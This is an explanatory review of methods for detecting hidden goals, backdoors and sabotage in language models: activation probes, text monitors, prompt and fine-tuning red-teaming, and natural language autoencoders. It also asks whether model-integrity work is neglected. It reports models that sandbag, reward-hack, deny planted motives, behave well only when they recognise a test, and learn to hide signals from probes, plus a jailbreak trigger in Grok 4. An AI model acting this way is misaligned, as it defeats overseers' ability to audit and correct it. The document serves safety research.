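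The conditions favoured the probes in some respects. The text monitors were not the strongest available because they did not see the reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that access to it makes text monitors better, but Hollinsworth and colleagues left it out because they expect it to become less informative. Commercial monitors based on Claude and GPT models did worse than the best open ones because their providers blocked some of the requests. On BashArena, the probes also got a broad hint, since the added question asked about "a hidden side task". Less specific questions produced false alarms in the long runs. Flagging 1% of harmless steps is also a lot for an agent that takes many steps in a session.

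Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports related results for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the task. Goodfire used the difference between a model's average activations on simple examples of cheating code and honest code as a signal, then looked for the internet text that raised it most. One passage was about computers designed to be fast only during speed tests, which suggests that the signal represents something more general than bad code. Goodfire's probes caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors missed. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

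### Identical answers, different models

An agent that sabotages a task leaves evidence in its actions, but a text monitor has much less evidence to use when the same sentence is true from one model and false from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with eight versions of a 27-billion-parameter model. Other researchers had trained seven of them to pursue a hidden goal, such as inventing citations on AI safety questions, and to deny it. When asked about a particular goal, a version that has it may give exactly the same denial as a version that doesn't.

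The probes separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight versions. The AUROC was 81% and 83% for two others and 63% for the last. In a different test, on models developed in China, the probes distinguished truthful from false answers to politically sensitive questions with an AUROC of at least 98% for all but the smallest model.

These results support the second premise, that activations contain a readable trace, but a much simpler signal detected hidden goals about as well. When asked a question like "Did you respond truthfully?", the model assigns a probability to each possible reply, even if it then gives the dishonest one. Comparing the probabilities of "No" and "Yes" gave a median AUROC of 91.3% across the eight versions, compared with 90.8% for the best-studied probe. A developer could share these probabilities with an auditor without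 exposing the weights or activations. However, the best probes were better than this signal at catching sabotage with few false alarms.

### Rereading the text

Activations result from processing text, so a probe that correctly flags a lie may be detecting only the words that a careful reader would notice. Another October 2026 study, *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues), tries to separate these visible cues from information found only in the model's computations. It tests how well a monitor does when it sees the same conversation but not the computations that produced the answer.

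They gave models anecdotes from an online forum and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. The user's message also hinted at an answer. Suppose the hint is "no" and the model answers "no". It may have given in to the hint, or it may have held that view anyway. Oldfield and colleagues found out by asking the same question without the hint. In their notation, the label is

y = 1 if q_c ≠ q* and q = q*, otherwise 0

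where q* is the hinted answer, q the model's answer with the hint, and q_c its answer without the hint. They kept only cases in which the model gave the hinted answer, and they switched off written reasoning. A monitor then saw a hint followed by an answer that agreed with it, whether or not the hint had made the difference.

Their monitor is a set of small trainable additions to the model's own weights. These become active only after the conversation has ended, when the monitor answers the question "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" from the stored results of the model's computation. For comparison, Oldfield and colleagues trained monitors on three altered versions of each conversation, all run through the same model:

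- a paraphrase of the user's message, with the same answer;
- the original words packed into a single message, with tags to show who had written what;
- the original conversation with an added instruction, which told the model that it would see a replay.

All the monitors had to predict what had happened in the original conversation. The table gives the AUROC of the monitors, the untrained model answering the question itself, and a simple measure of confidence.

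| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model asked directly | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Confidence in the answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Monitor, paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Monitor, single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, replay instruction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, original computations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

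The original computations helped every time, but never by more than 0.014 over the best altered version. An advantage of that size would put about 14 more pairs of conversations in the right order out of 1,000, where each pair has one conversation in which the hint changed the answer and one in which it did not. The pattern was the same in a second task, in which an agent reviewed code containing a planted instruction to accept it.

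The model's confidence was also a surprisingly good indicator of whether a hint had changed its answer. If the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.45, the log of their ratio is close to zero, and the hint may well have changed the answer. At 0.99 and 0.01, the model would probably have given the same answer without the hint. Here too, the output probabilities contained much of the useful information in the activations.

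Every method did worse than its overall average on the harder cases, in which rewording the anecdote changed the model's unhinted answer. The confidence measure fell by as much as 0.275, while the monitor with the original computations had the highest average on these cases for all four models, often by a comparatively large margin. Activations should help most here, because the outcome depends on details of the computation that are hard to predict from the text.

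The study casts doubt on the idea that the moment of the original decision leaves a unique signature. It does not show that an ordinary text monitor could replace a probe, because the altered conversations still ran through the model under study. Every monitor in the table except the confidence measure and the untrained model drew on that model's internal processing of the text, and all of them required its weights or at least its probabilities. The experiments also covered only choices between two answers, made without written reasoning, by models with at most 32 billion parameters. A long plan by an agent might leave more of a trace.

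Oldfield and colleagues found that replaying the exact tokens through the same weights worked almost as well as using activations stored during the live run. Operators can therefore keep transcripts and recompute the activations when they investigate an incident, which takes far less storage than recording every activation. This would not have worked after the Hugging Face incident, because some transcripts were false and the model was unavailable.

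### Earlier comparisons

Results from earlier studies were mixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues list several in which probes did at least as well as text monitors, including one on predicting from the chain of thought whether an answer would be safe, and one on models that respond to dangerous requests with deliberately false answers. They also cite a study in which white-box tools gave an automated auditor no advantage. Oldfield and colleagues mention two more negative results. In one, on factual recall questions, text-only methods matched methods that translate activations into words. In the other, access to activations did not improve predictions of a model's behaviour. In Google DeepMind's tests on cyber misuse, described above, language-model classifiers did slightly better than the best probe.

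Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. Where the text contains the answer, as in factual recall or an open request for malware, a good text monitor can find it and activations add little. When a model has a hidden goal, the text does not contain the answer, and activations have more to add. The quality of the probe also matters. Cooney and colleagues found earlier in 2026 that probes were ineffective on the seven versions with hidden goals, but a few months later Hollinsworth and colleagues got good results on most of the same models with more varied training data and larger probes. A negative result may therefore reflect the limits of one probe more than those of the activations, but a developer who deploys a weak probe is still poorly protected.

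### Situations the probe has not met

The sabotage results are encouraging for the third premise, since the probes were trained mostly on short artificial chats but still worked on long sessions with tools. But Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained a version of their model that exposed a limit. When its instructions said the user was a business customer, it steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denied doing so. It behaved normally for users on the free tier.

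| Customer in the instructions | AUROC for false denials | Share of false denials caught, with 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 99.7% | 94% |
| Free tier | 75% | 2% |

The model had the same weights in both rows. The free-tier conversation probably did not activate the hidden goal, so the model's denial did not conflict with anything it was computing. Similarly, the AUROC for the version that deliberately did badly at maths rose from 63% to 93% once the conversation included an example of this behaviour. A probe can detect what a model is computing in the current conversation, but it may find no trace of a disposition that is dormant at the time. This is less of a problem for a live monitor than for an auditor, because the monitor also runs when the business customer uses the model.

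Even when a signal is present, its meaning may change with the data. Henry mentions a neuron in BERT, an older language model, that seemed to represent a single simple concept in one dataset but not in another. Alarm thresholds can also shift considerably between sources of traffic, as the previous section described.

A model or an attacker may also work against the probe. Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, according to Henry, but they needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training. Most users have neither, but the developer has both and could cause the problem by accident if it rewarded a model for not setting off the probe. The model might then learn to hide the signal instead of behaving better. Text monitors carry the same risk, because a model that loses reward for admitting bad intentions in its chain of thought may simply stop writing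 them down.

### Using both

A second monitor helps a developer to the extent that it catches what the first misses. Suppose a text monitor catches 80% of sabotage and a probe catches 70%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, and together they catch 94%. If the probe catches only cases that the text monitor has already caught, the total stays at 80%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Henry quotes, argues that an interpretability method that misses many things still adds value if its errors differ from those of the other safeguards. False alarms also add up, so the developer has to raise both thresholds or send the alarms to a further check.

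Outsiders rarely have this choice. For closed models, Henry proposes running a smaller open-weight model on the same text and reading its internals instead. This might reveal what the conversation is about, but it could not distinguish two closed models that give the same denial for different reasons.

| | Internal monitor | Text filter or monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The running model's activations, and labelled examples for training | Inputs and outputs, plus the chain of thought if the developer shares it |
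| Cost | Very little computing per token for a probe; more with added questions | Low for a small classifier, high for a capable model that reads everything |
| Explanation offered | Usually just a score; methods that turn activations into words sometimes make things up | Often a written reason, which a person can compare with the text |
| Range of harms covered | Whatever its training examples represent, sometimes even if the text shows nothing | Anything its training or instructions describe, if the text shows it |
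| Use on closed models by outsiders | Only if the developer provides activations | Possible for anyone who sees the inputs and outputs |
| After a model update | Needs retesting, and perhaps retraining | Usually still runs unchanged, but catches less if the new model writes down less of its reasoning |

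## Compared with red-teaming

Filters and monitors work while people use a model. Red-teaming usually happens earlier, when a developer is deciding whether to release the model. The testers send prompts and read the answers, which limits what they can learn.

### What prompting can prove

One harmful answer proves that the model can give it, and other people can check by repeating the prompt. If none of the tested prompts produces a harmful answer, that proves much less. Suppose a backdoor's trigger is one of a million equally likely phrases. A tester who tries 10,000 different phrases has a 1% chance of finding it, and would need to try 500,000 for an even chance. The actual number of possible prompts is far larger, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens. That is vastly more than the number of particles in the known universe, as Che, Casper and colleagues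 (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

Good red-teamers use the results of earlier attempts to choose what to try next. Suppose a backdoor's trigger is a six-digit number, which allows a million possibilities. If the model's answers changed slightly with each correct digit, a tester could find the digits one at a time in at most 60 attempts. Many automated attacks work like this, changing a prompt a little at a time and keeping the changes that make a harmful answer more likely. They can't find a trigger this way if the backdoor responds only to the complete trigger, because a partly correct guess doesn't make the harmful answer more likely.

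Random testing is better suited to measuring how often a model fails in ordinary use. If the model fails on a share p of requests, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If 10,000 requests drawn at random from real traffic produce no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.03%. A service that answers 100 million requests a day could still fail on 30,000 of them. This bound doesn't apply to attackers, who choose the requests most likely to make the model fail.

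Testing with prompts alone may also miss misbehaviour, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's usual alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers calculated the difference between the activations produced by two contrasting prompts, and subtracted this "steering vector" from the model's activations during the tests. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and it then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Some of that misbehaviour could be a side effect of disturbing the activations, which Google DeepMind acknowledges is hard to rule out.

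### Tampering as a test

Testers can also alter the weights. Che and colleagues argue that developers should test models under attacks more severe than those they expect in use, just as engineers design buildings to withstand several times the load they expect.

They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried to remove its knowledge of dangerous biology with eight unlearning methods. They saved eight versions of the model for each method and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks:

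- Five used only prompts. One was a prompt written by a person, and the others were programs that search for effective text.
- Two disturbed the numbers inside the model while it ran.
- Four changed the weights. One removed some of them, one fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers.

Each attack had to work for any question, so it couldn't succeed by supplying the answer to a particular one. Che and colleagues rated each method with a score that also counts lost general ability:

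unlearning score = (drop in biology score − drop in general ability) ÷ (original biology score − 25)

The 25 is the percentage score expected from guessing. Circuit breaking, for example, lowered the biology score from 70% to 26% and general ability by about one point, so its unlearning score is (44 − 1) ÷ 45 = 0.96. The table shows the best version for five of the eight methods.

| Method | Biology score after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
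|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

A red-teamer who used only prompts would have concluded that circuit breaking had removed almost all of the knowledge, but fine-tuning brought nearly all of it back. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 steps or 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. So little training is very unlikely to have taught the model that much biology. TAR resisted the attacks best, but the model trained with it struggled to write fluently.

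Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could help developers anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. None of the unlearning methods had trained against the five prompt attacks, so these could stand in for unknown ones. On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of the two kinds of biology fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. They repeated the comparison with a secret prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, known only to the team members connected with the institute. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the secret attack on 60 models. These results are weaker evidence than results from 65 independent models would be, because all the models descend from one small model and many are successive versions of one another.

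### When tampering overstates the risk

Fine-tuning an open-weight model shows directly what a malicious user could do with it. The test may understate what that user could do, since they can fine-tune for more than 16 steps. The same applies to a closed model if its weights are stolen or if customers can fine-tune it through the developer's service. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported red-teaming before it released the Llama 2 and Llama 3 weights did not include such tests.

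For a closed model that customers can only prompt, the estimate can be far too high. No prompt can make the original toy network give the dangerous answer, but it gives that answer after four steps of fine-tuning. Nobody can check every input to a large model, so an ability recovered by fine-tuning is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a prompt could produce the same behavior.

Biology fine-tuning is also a poor way to rank closed models. It brought four of the five unlearned models in the table to between 57% and 71%, regardless of how well they resisted prompt attacks. The success of gentler tampering, such as fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, correlated more closely with the success of prompt attacks. Che and colleagues used sets of four attacks to predict the worst result from any prompt attack. Including tampering attacks in the set raised the correlation between predicted and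 actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. This improvement is modest, but the tampering attacks needed less computation than the best prompt attacks.

The amount of training also matters. Fine-tuning on a large collection of biology papers could give the model new knowledge, and the test would then measure how fast it learns rather than the hidden capabilities it already had.

Tampering can also expose a model that deliberately does badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to hide their abilities unless they received a password, and another team tried to identify them. The first team's models evaded black-box detection by imitating weaker models, but training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden ability in all of them. Probes looked promising, but the second team had trouble interpreting the scores and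 deciding how far to trust them. A model that sandbags because of its own reasoning might be harder to expose than one with a password. The training method also needs a correct answer to demonstrate, so the tester must first have a hypothesis about which ability the model is hiding.

### Turning activations into words

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, can suggest such hypotheses. An NLA uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations for a single token at one layer in place of a word and describes them in a few short passages. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recreate the activations from that description, and training rewards the verbalizer when the match is close.

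The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activations)

If the activations are (0.8, 0.6) and the reconstructor produces (0.6, 0.8), the squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.4, the FVE is 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.4 = 0.8. The NLAs in the paper reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

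This measure does not require the description to be readable or true, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries in which another Claude model guessed what a model reading the text might be thinking about. In early experiments without this training, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text while the FVE went up.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Pre-release versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model used it, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data. They found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. A red-teamer could have discovered the language switching with prompts, but would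 have had more trouble finding the cause.

In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own result. They mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect an output, supported the finding that the model had calculated 491 before using the tool.

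The audit also looked for unspoken awareness of being tested. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, had the NLA describe the activations, and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this method flagged 16% of responses in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never wrote in that test that it suspected one. The method flagged 26% of responses on a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

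Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when it should. They compared tests with real use. They also steered the model's activations towards or away from test awareness, and the measure rose or fell accordingly. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more like real requests, the measure fell or stayed the same in every test, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

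These checks make it likely that the descriptions contain real information about test awareness, but the percentages mean little on their own. One description out of 50 was enough to flag a response, so small errors add up. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, about 5% of responses would be flagged by mistake. Some of the descriptions counted as awareness only named the style of a well-known exam, and a model can recognise an exam question without concluding that somebody is evaluating it.

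### An auditing game

To test whether NLAs help an auditor, the same researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to find out why the model behaved oddly.

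According to Anthropic, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and no access to the training data. Without the NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. If ten such audits were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. However, somebody would still have to recognise the right report among the ten.

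The agent also had an advantage that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA at a layer where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the underlying motive. An agent that could search the first-phase training data, which contained the invented documents, did well without an NLA, and adding one did not improve its results.

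An NLA generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens. In practice, an auditor has to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine.

### White-box tools in AuditBench

A larger comparison, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), gave less encouraging results. It planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The models learned the behaviours from documents describing them or conversations demonstrating them, and were then trained not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and succeeded if at least one of its ten guesses was right.

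The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary chat alone. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without access to activations. They had a second AI model write many varied prompts, for example by supplying the start of an answer for the audited model to continue. Many of these tools need more control over the input than an ordinary chat window offers, so customers of a closed model may not be able to use them.

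The effect of white-box tools depended on how the models had been trained. On models that had learned the behaviour from documents and received mild training against confessing, the five tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned it from demonstrations. On models that had also been penalised for confessing, they lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The most harmful tool steered models towards honesty, which made them admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent pursued false leads.

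Hollinsworth and colleagues cite this study as a failure of white-box tools. That fairly describes the averages but leaves out some large successes. On one model, chat alone uncovered a hidden opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 attempts. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, raised this to 14, and the best black-box tools reached 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped there, while one black-box tool found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts.

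Sheshadri and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the agent. In one case, a model cheated by writing code to fit known test cases. One tool identified features related to the input format of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have made better use of the same evidence. Haiku 4.5 was a small model, and the study did not include NLAs, so its results don't contradict Anthropic's.

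*Pando* (2026) suggests a further explanation. It trained models to make decisions by a hidden set of rules. Some of the models explained their decisions truthfully, some misleadingly and some not at all. An agent saw ten questions and answers and had to predict further decisions. When the explanations were truthful, prompting did at least as well as every white-box method. When they were missing or misleading, methods that measured how strongly each part of the input affected the decision gave the agent an advantage. Many AuditBench models may have been closer to the truthful models, because varied prompts could still get them to reveal their hidden behaviour.

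But prompting is not a reliable substitute on difficult models either. When models had learned the behaviour from demonstrations and been penalised for confessing, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### The pragmatic turn

Researchers once hoped that interpretability would avoid this kind of uncertainty by working out in full how a model computes its answers. In the December 2025 post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved away from this goal. The team was "disappointed by the amount of progress", including its own, and thought near-complete reverse-engineering was far out of reach. It now chooses problems that matter for safety, tries the simplest method first, and judges the result by whether it solves a measurable task.

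The main disappointment was sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a limited number of recurring features. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately these features could rebuild the activation. It expected probes based on them to work better than ordinary probes in unfamiliar situations, but they mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders also didn't beat simple steering at suppressing test awareness in Sonnet 4.5. The team still considers them useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and it doesn't tell other researchers to give up on reverse-engineering.

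Some readers objected to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One commenter argued that curiosity drives the most important discoveries, and that Newton or Darwin could not have predicted what their work would be good for. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could substantially reduce the risks from AI.

The team's standard also applies to NLAs, which came out five months later. Training rewards an NLA for rebuilding activations accurately, but the team had learned little from that kind of measure about whether sparse autoencoders were useful. By that standard, the language-switching case and the auditing game are better evidence for NLAs than a high FVE.

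### Questions each method can answer

| Question | Method | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model give this harmful answer? | Prompting, where one success is enough | If every attempt fails, whether a better prompt exists |
| How often does it fail in ordinary use? | A random sample of real requests | What attackers or rare triggers could do |
| Does it still have an ability that it doesn't show? | Fine-tuning on a small amount of data | Whether any prompt could reach the ability |
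| Does it behave well only because it recognises a test? | Steering, or making the tests more realistic | Whether the change affected the behaviour in other ways |
| Why did it behave this way? | Reading its activations | Whether the description is correct |

### Checking a description

An NLA can get a high score with false descriptions. Suppose the verbalizer writes "cats" whenever the activations are about dogs, and the reconstructor learns that "cats" means dogs. The reconstructor then recovers the activations perfectly, but the description misleads anyone who reads it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that successful reconstruction shows only that the text is enough to identify the activations. They compare the problem to treating a model's chain of thought as a faithful report of its reasoning.

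Experiments on small models show that this can happen in practice. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a project from summer 2026, prepared an NLA with deliberately false summaries. After the full training, it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, although judges rated only 0.7% of its claims as plausible, and only 7.6% of the normal NLA's. In another experiment, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary. Training did remove that sentence, probably because it took up space without helping the reconstruction.

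Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed individual claims in an NLA's descriptions and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of the specific claims, though the real share is probably higher because the test often missed information known to be present. In artificial settings where the truth was known exactly, Dingeto found private codes like the one about cats and dogs. A second, separately trained reconstructor did not decode them, so auditors could use one to check for such codes.

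The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models have similar problems. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found the descriptions informative enough for another language model to answer questions about the original text with 79% to 86% accuracy. Yet the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the descriptions' individual claims. One description gave three different names as a musician's real name, all of them invented. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs themselves, contradicted or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found a roughly constant rate for its Claude models.

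These percentages measure whether the text supports a claim, not whether the claim is right about what the model was computing. The suggestion that Opus 4.6 thought an English-speaking user was Russian would have counted as unsupported, because nothing in the text indicated it, yet it led to the discovery of the faulty training data. An auditor can easily discard a made-up quotation by checking the transcript, but it is much harder to tell an invented thought from a real one.

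Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA's claims about broad themes are more reliable than its claims about details, and that claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. A stronger check is to change the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model wrote a line that fitted the new plan. If a description suggests a hidden behaviour, the auditor can also look for a prompt that triggers it, which others can test without trusting the NLA.

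## Is internal integrity neglected?

Several researchers argue that AI developers and funders neglect the integrity of models. The argument has four premises:

1. Failures inside models could cause severe harm.
2. Filters, text monitors and prompt tests don't cover these failures well.
3. Work on them receives less effort than their importance warrants.
4. More effort would help.

The comparisons in the last two sections support the second premise for only some failures. A language model that reads the text is about as good as a probe at spotting a request for malware. But when black-box auditors didn't know which politician to ask about, they found no trace of the loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted, and no filter checks whether a service is running the approved weights.

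### Few people or too few people

A field can be small without being neglected, because its problem may be minor or so hard that extra people would achieve little. Suppose the total value of the work on a problem depends on its importance, I, and the number of people working on it, n:

value = I × ln(n)

If n people work on a problem of importance I, the next person to join then adds about I/n. If 15 people work on a problem of importance 1, a newcomer adds 1/15, or about 0.07. If 150 people work on a problem of importance 20, a newcomer adds 20/150, or about 0.13. The larger field is more neglected, although ten times as many people work in it. Counts of papers and staff help estimate only n, so judging neglect also requires an estimate of I.

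Whether internal integrity is neglected also depends on what it is compared with. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies. Nearly all safety work looks neglected compared with the effort that goes into building AI. The narrower claim about internal integrity is that it gets too small a share of the work on making AI safe and secure.

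### The case for neglect

Banerjee and Aarne base their argument on the three goals of information security: confidentiality, availability and integrity. RAND's report provides a framework for confidentiality, although companies have put only part of it into practice. Companies have a commercial reason to protect availability, because they immediately lose revenue and customers during an outage. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has no comparable framework and gets too little attention from government and industry.

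They concede that an integrity failure would also hurt a company's reputation, so the difference from availability is one of degree. Customers notice an outage within minutes, but a backdoor may never be discovered. Parts of the missing framework already exist. NIST's classification of attacks covers poisoned data and altered parameters, and the SL5 draft includes some integrity measures. But there is still no common scale that would let a customer ask whether a model is protected against tampering by, for example, a criminal group or a state.

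*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* similarly describes one kind of failure, secret loyalties, as a distinct and neglected threat, and calls for the research community to prioritise it. It also describes the threat as tractable, because every loyalty has a principal.

The people who make these claims work on the subjects they call neglected. In a post about AI integrity, Banerjee invites collaborators and offers to help them find funding. Their involvement is a reason to look for evidence from people with no stake in the answer, but it doesn't make the claims wrong, and specialists are often the first to notice a gap.

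### How bad the harm could be

Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an imagined attack in 2028. Chinese operatives poison the training data of a coding agent that writes much of America's software, and the agent inserts subtle security holes whenever it recognises an American codebase. The developer takes nine months to notice, and by then nobody can tell which software is safe.

In his post, Banerjee doubts his own scenario. Testing before release would quite plausibly catch a backdoor that fires in every American codebase. One triggered by an obscure string such as "var_47" is easier to hide, but it affects only code that contains the string. He thinks more capable AI would ease this trade-off between reach and concealment. For example, one triggered agent could pass the trigger on to other agents built on the same model, much as a computer worm spreads.

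The cases known so far are mild. Grok 4 dropped its safeguards when a user typed "!Pliny", because its training data was full of jailbreaks by the researcher Pliny. Banerjee found no evidence that anyone had intended this. Russia's Pravda network consists of about 150 websites with millions of articles written to attract AI companies' web crawlers, but Banerjee found no good evidence that it had changed how models behave. A preliminary study found disinformation in only 5% of chatbot answers, and attributed it more to a lack of reliable sources on those subjects than to manipulation of training data.

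Severe harm from a corrupted model is still a forecast, but it is reasonable to take seriously because backdoors work in the laboratory and reliance on AI models is growing. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023.

### Counting papers

The most useful count of AI safety papers by subdomain comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of how AI safety research treats harm to Black people. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The models identified 2,182 safety papers and assigned each to one of 19 subdomains.

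None of the 19 is devoted to backdoors, poisoned data or weight integrity. The closest to hidden behaviour are scheming and deception (14 papers), auditing and third-party evaluation (13), and model organisms (3), which are models researchers train to misbehave. A broader definition of internal work would add interpretability (761) and monitoring (18).

| Boundary | Subdomains counted | Papers | Share of safety papers |
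|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Scheming and deception, auditing, model organisms | 30 | 1.4% |
| Broad | The same, plus interpretability and monitoring | 809 | 37.1% |

The broad share is 27 times the narrow one, so two people could reasonably disagree from the same data about whether internal work is rare or one of the largest parts of the field. Any claim that internal work is neglected therefore needs a definition of internal work.

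Both figures are rough. The narrow count includes papers on scheming that nobody planted and audits that may use only prompts. It leaves out any backdoor papers that the models classified under adversarial robustness. Adding all 127 papers in that subdomain would raise the narrow share to 7.2%. The broad count includes general research on how models, even toy models, represent information, and this research may never help anyone find a backdoor.

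Other relevant papers may be missing from the 2,182 because Silva and Oduro treat robustness research on image classifiers as work on reliability, not safety. Only 27% of the papers that an earlier study had called safety research were in their safety class, and 63% were in reliability or general machine learning.

A low count at these conferences also doesn't mean that little work is being done elsewhere. The same data contains one paper on biological risks, yet Anthropic has spent years building classifiers against biological misuse, and much of the work on tamper resistance concerns the same danger. Shares can mislead too, since interpretability and monitoring fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, but the number of such papers rose from about 19 to about 417 because safety research as a whole grew so fast.

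Rarity also doesn't distinguish integrity from other subjects that researchers call neglected. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that AI safety overlooks addiction to AI systems and the loss of skills through relying on them. They found ten papers on risks to cognition and mental health among about 18,000 at leading AI conferences in 2025, or 0.06%. The 30 papers in the narrow count are 0.04% of Silva and Oduro's collection. The two shares are nearly the same, so they don't give a funder a reason to choose one subject over the other.

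*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identifies a different gap, based on 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. Company research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with matters such as misinformation, medical and financial uses, or made-up answers. On this view, researchers already pay plenty of attention to models but too little to what happens once people use them. This gives some indirect support to two of the internal tasks, checking the running weights and reading activations on live requests, because both take place after release.

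### Counting people

Arb Research's review estimates how many people work on each research agenda and lists their papers and posts. The table shows the agendas closest to the internal tasks and two larger ones for comparison.

| Agenda | Closest internal task | Estimated staff | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|---|---|
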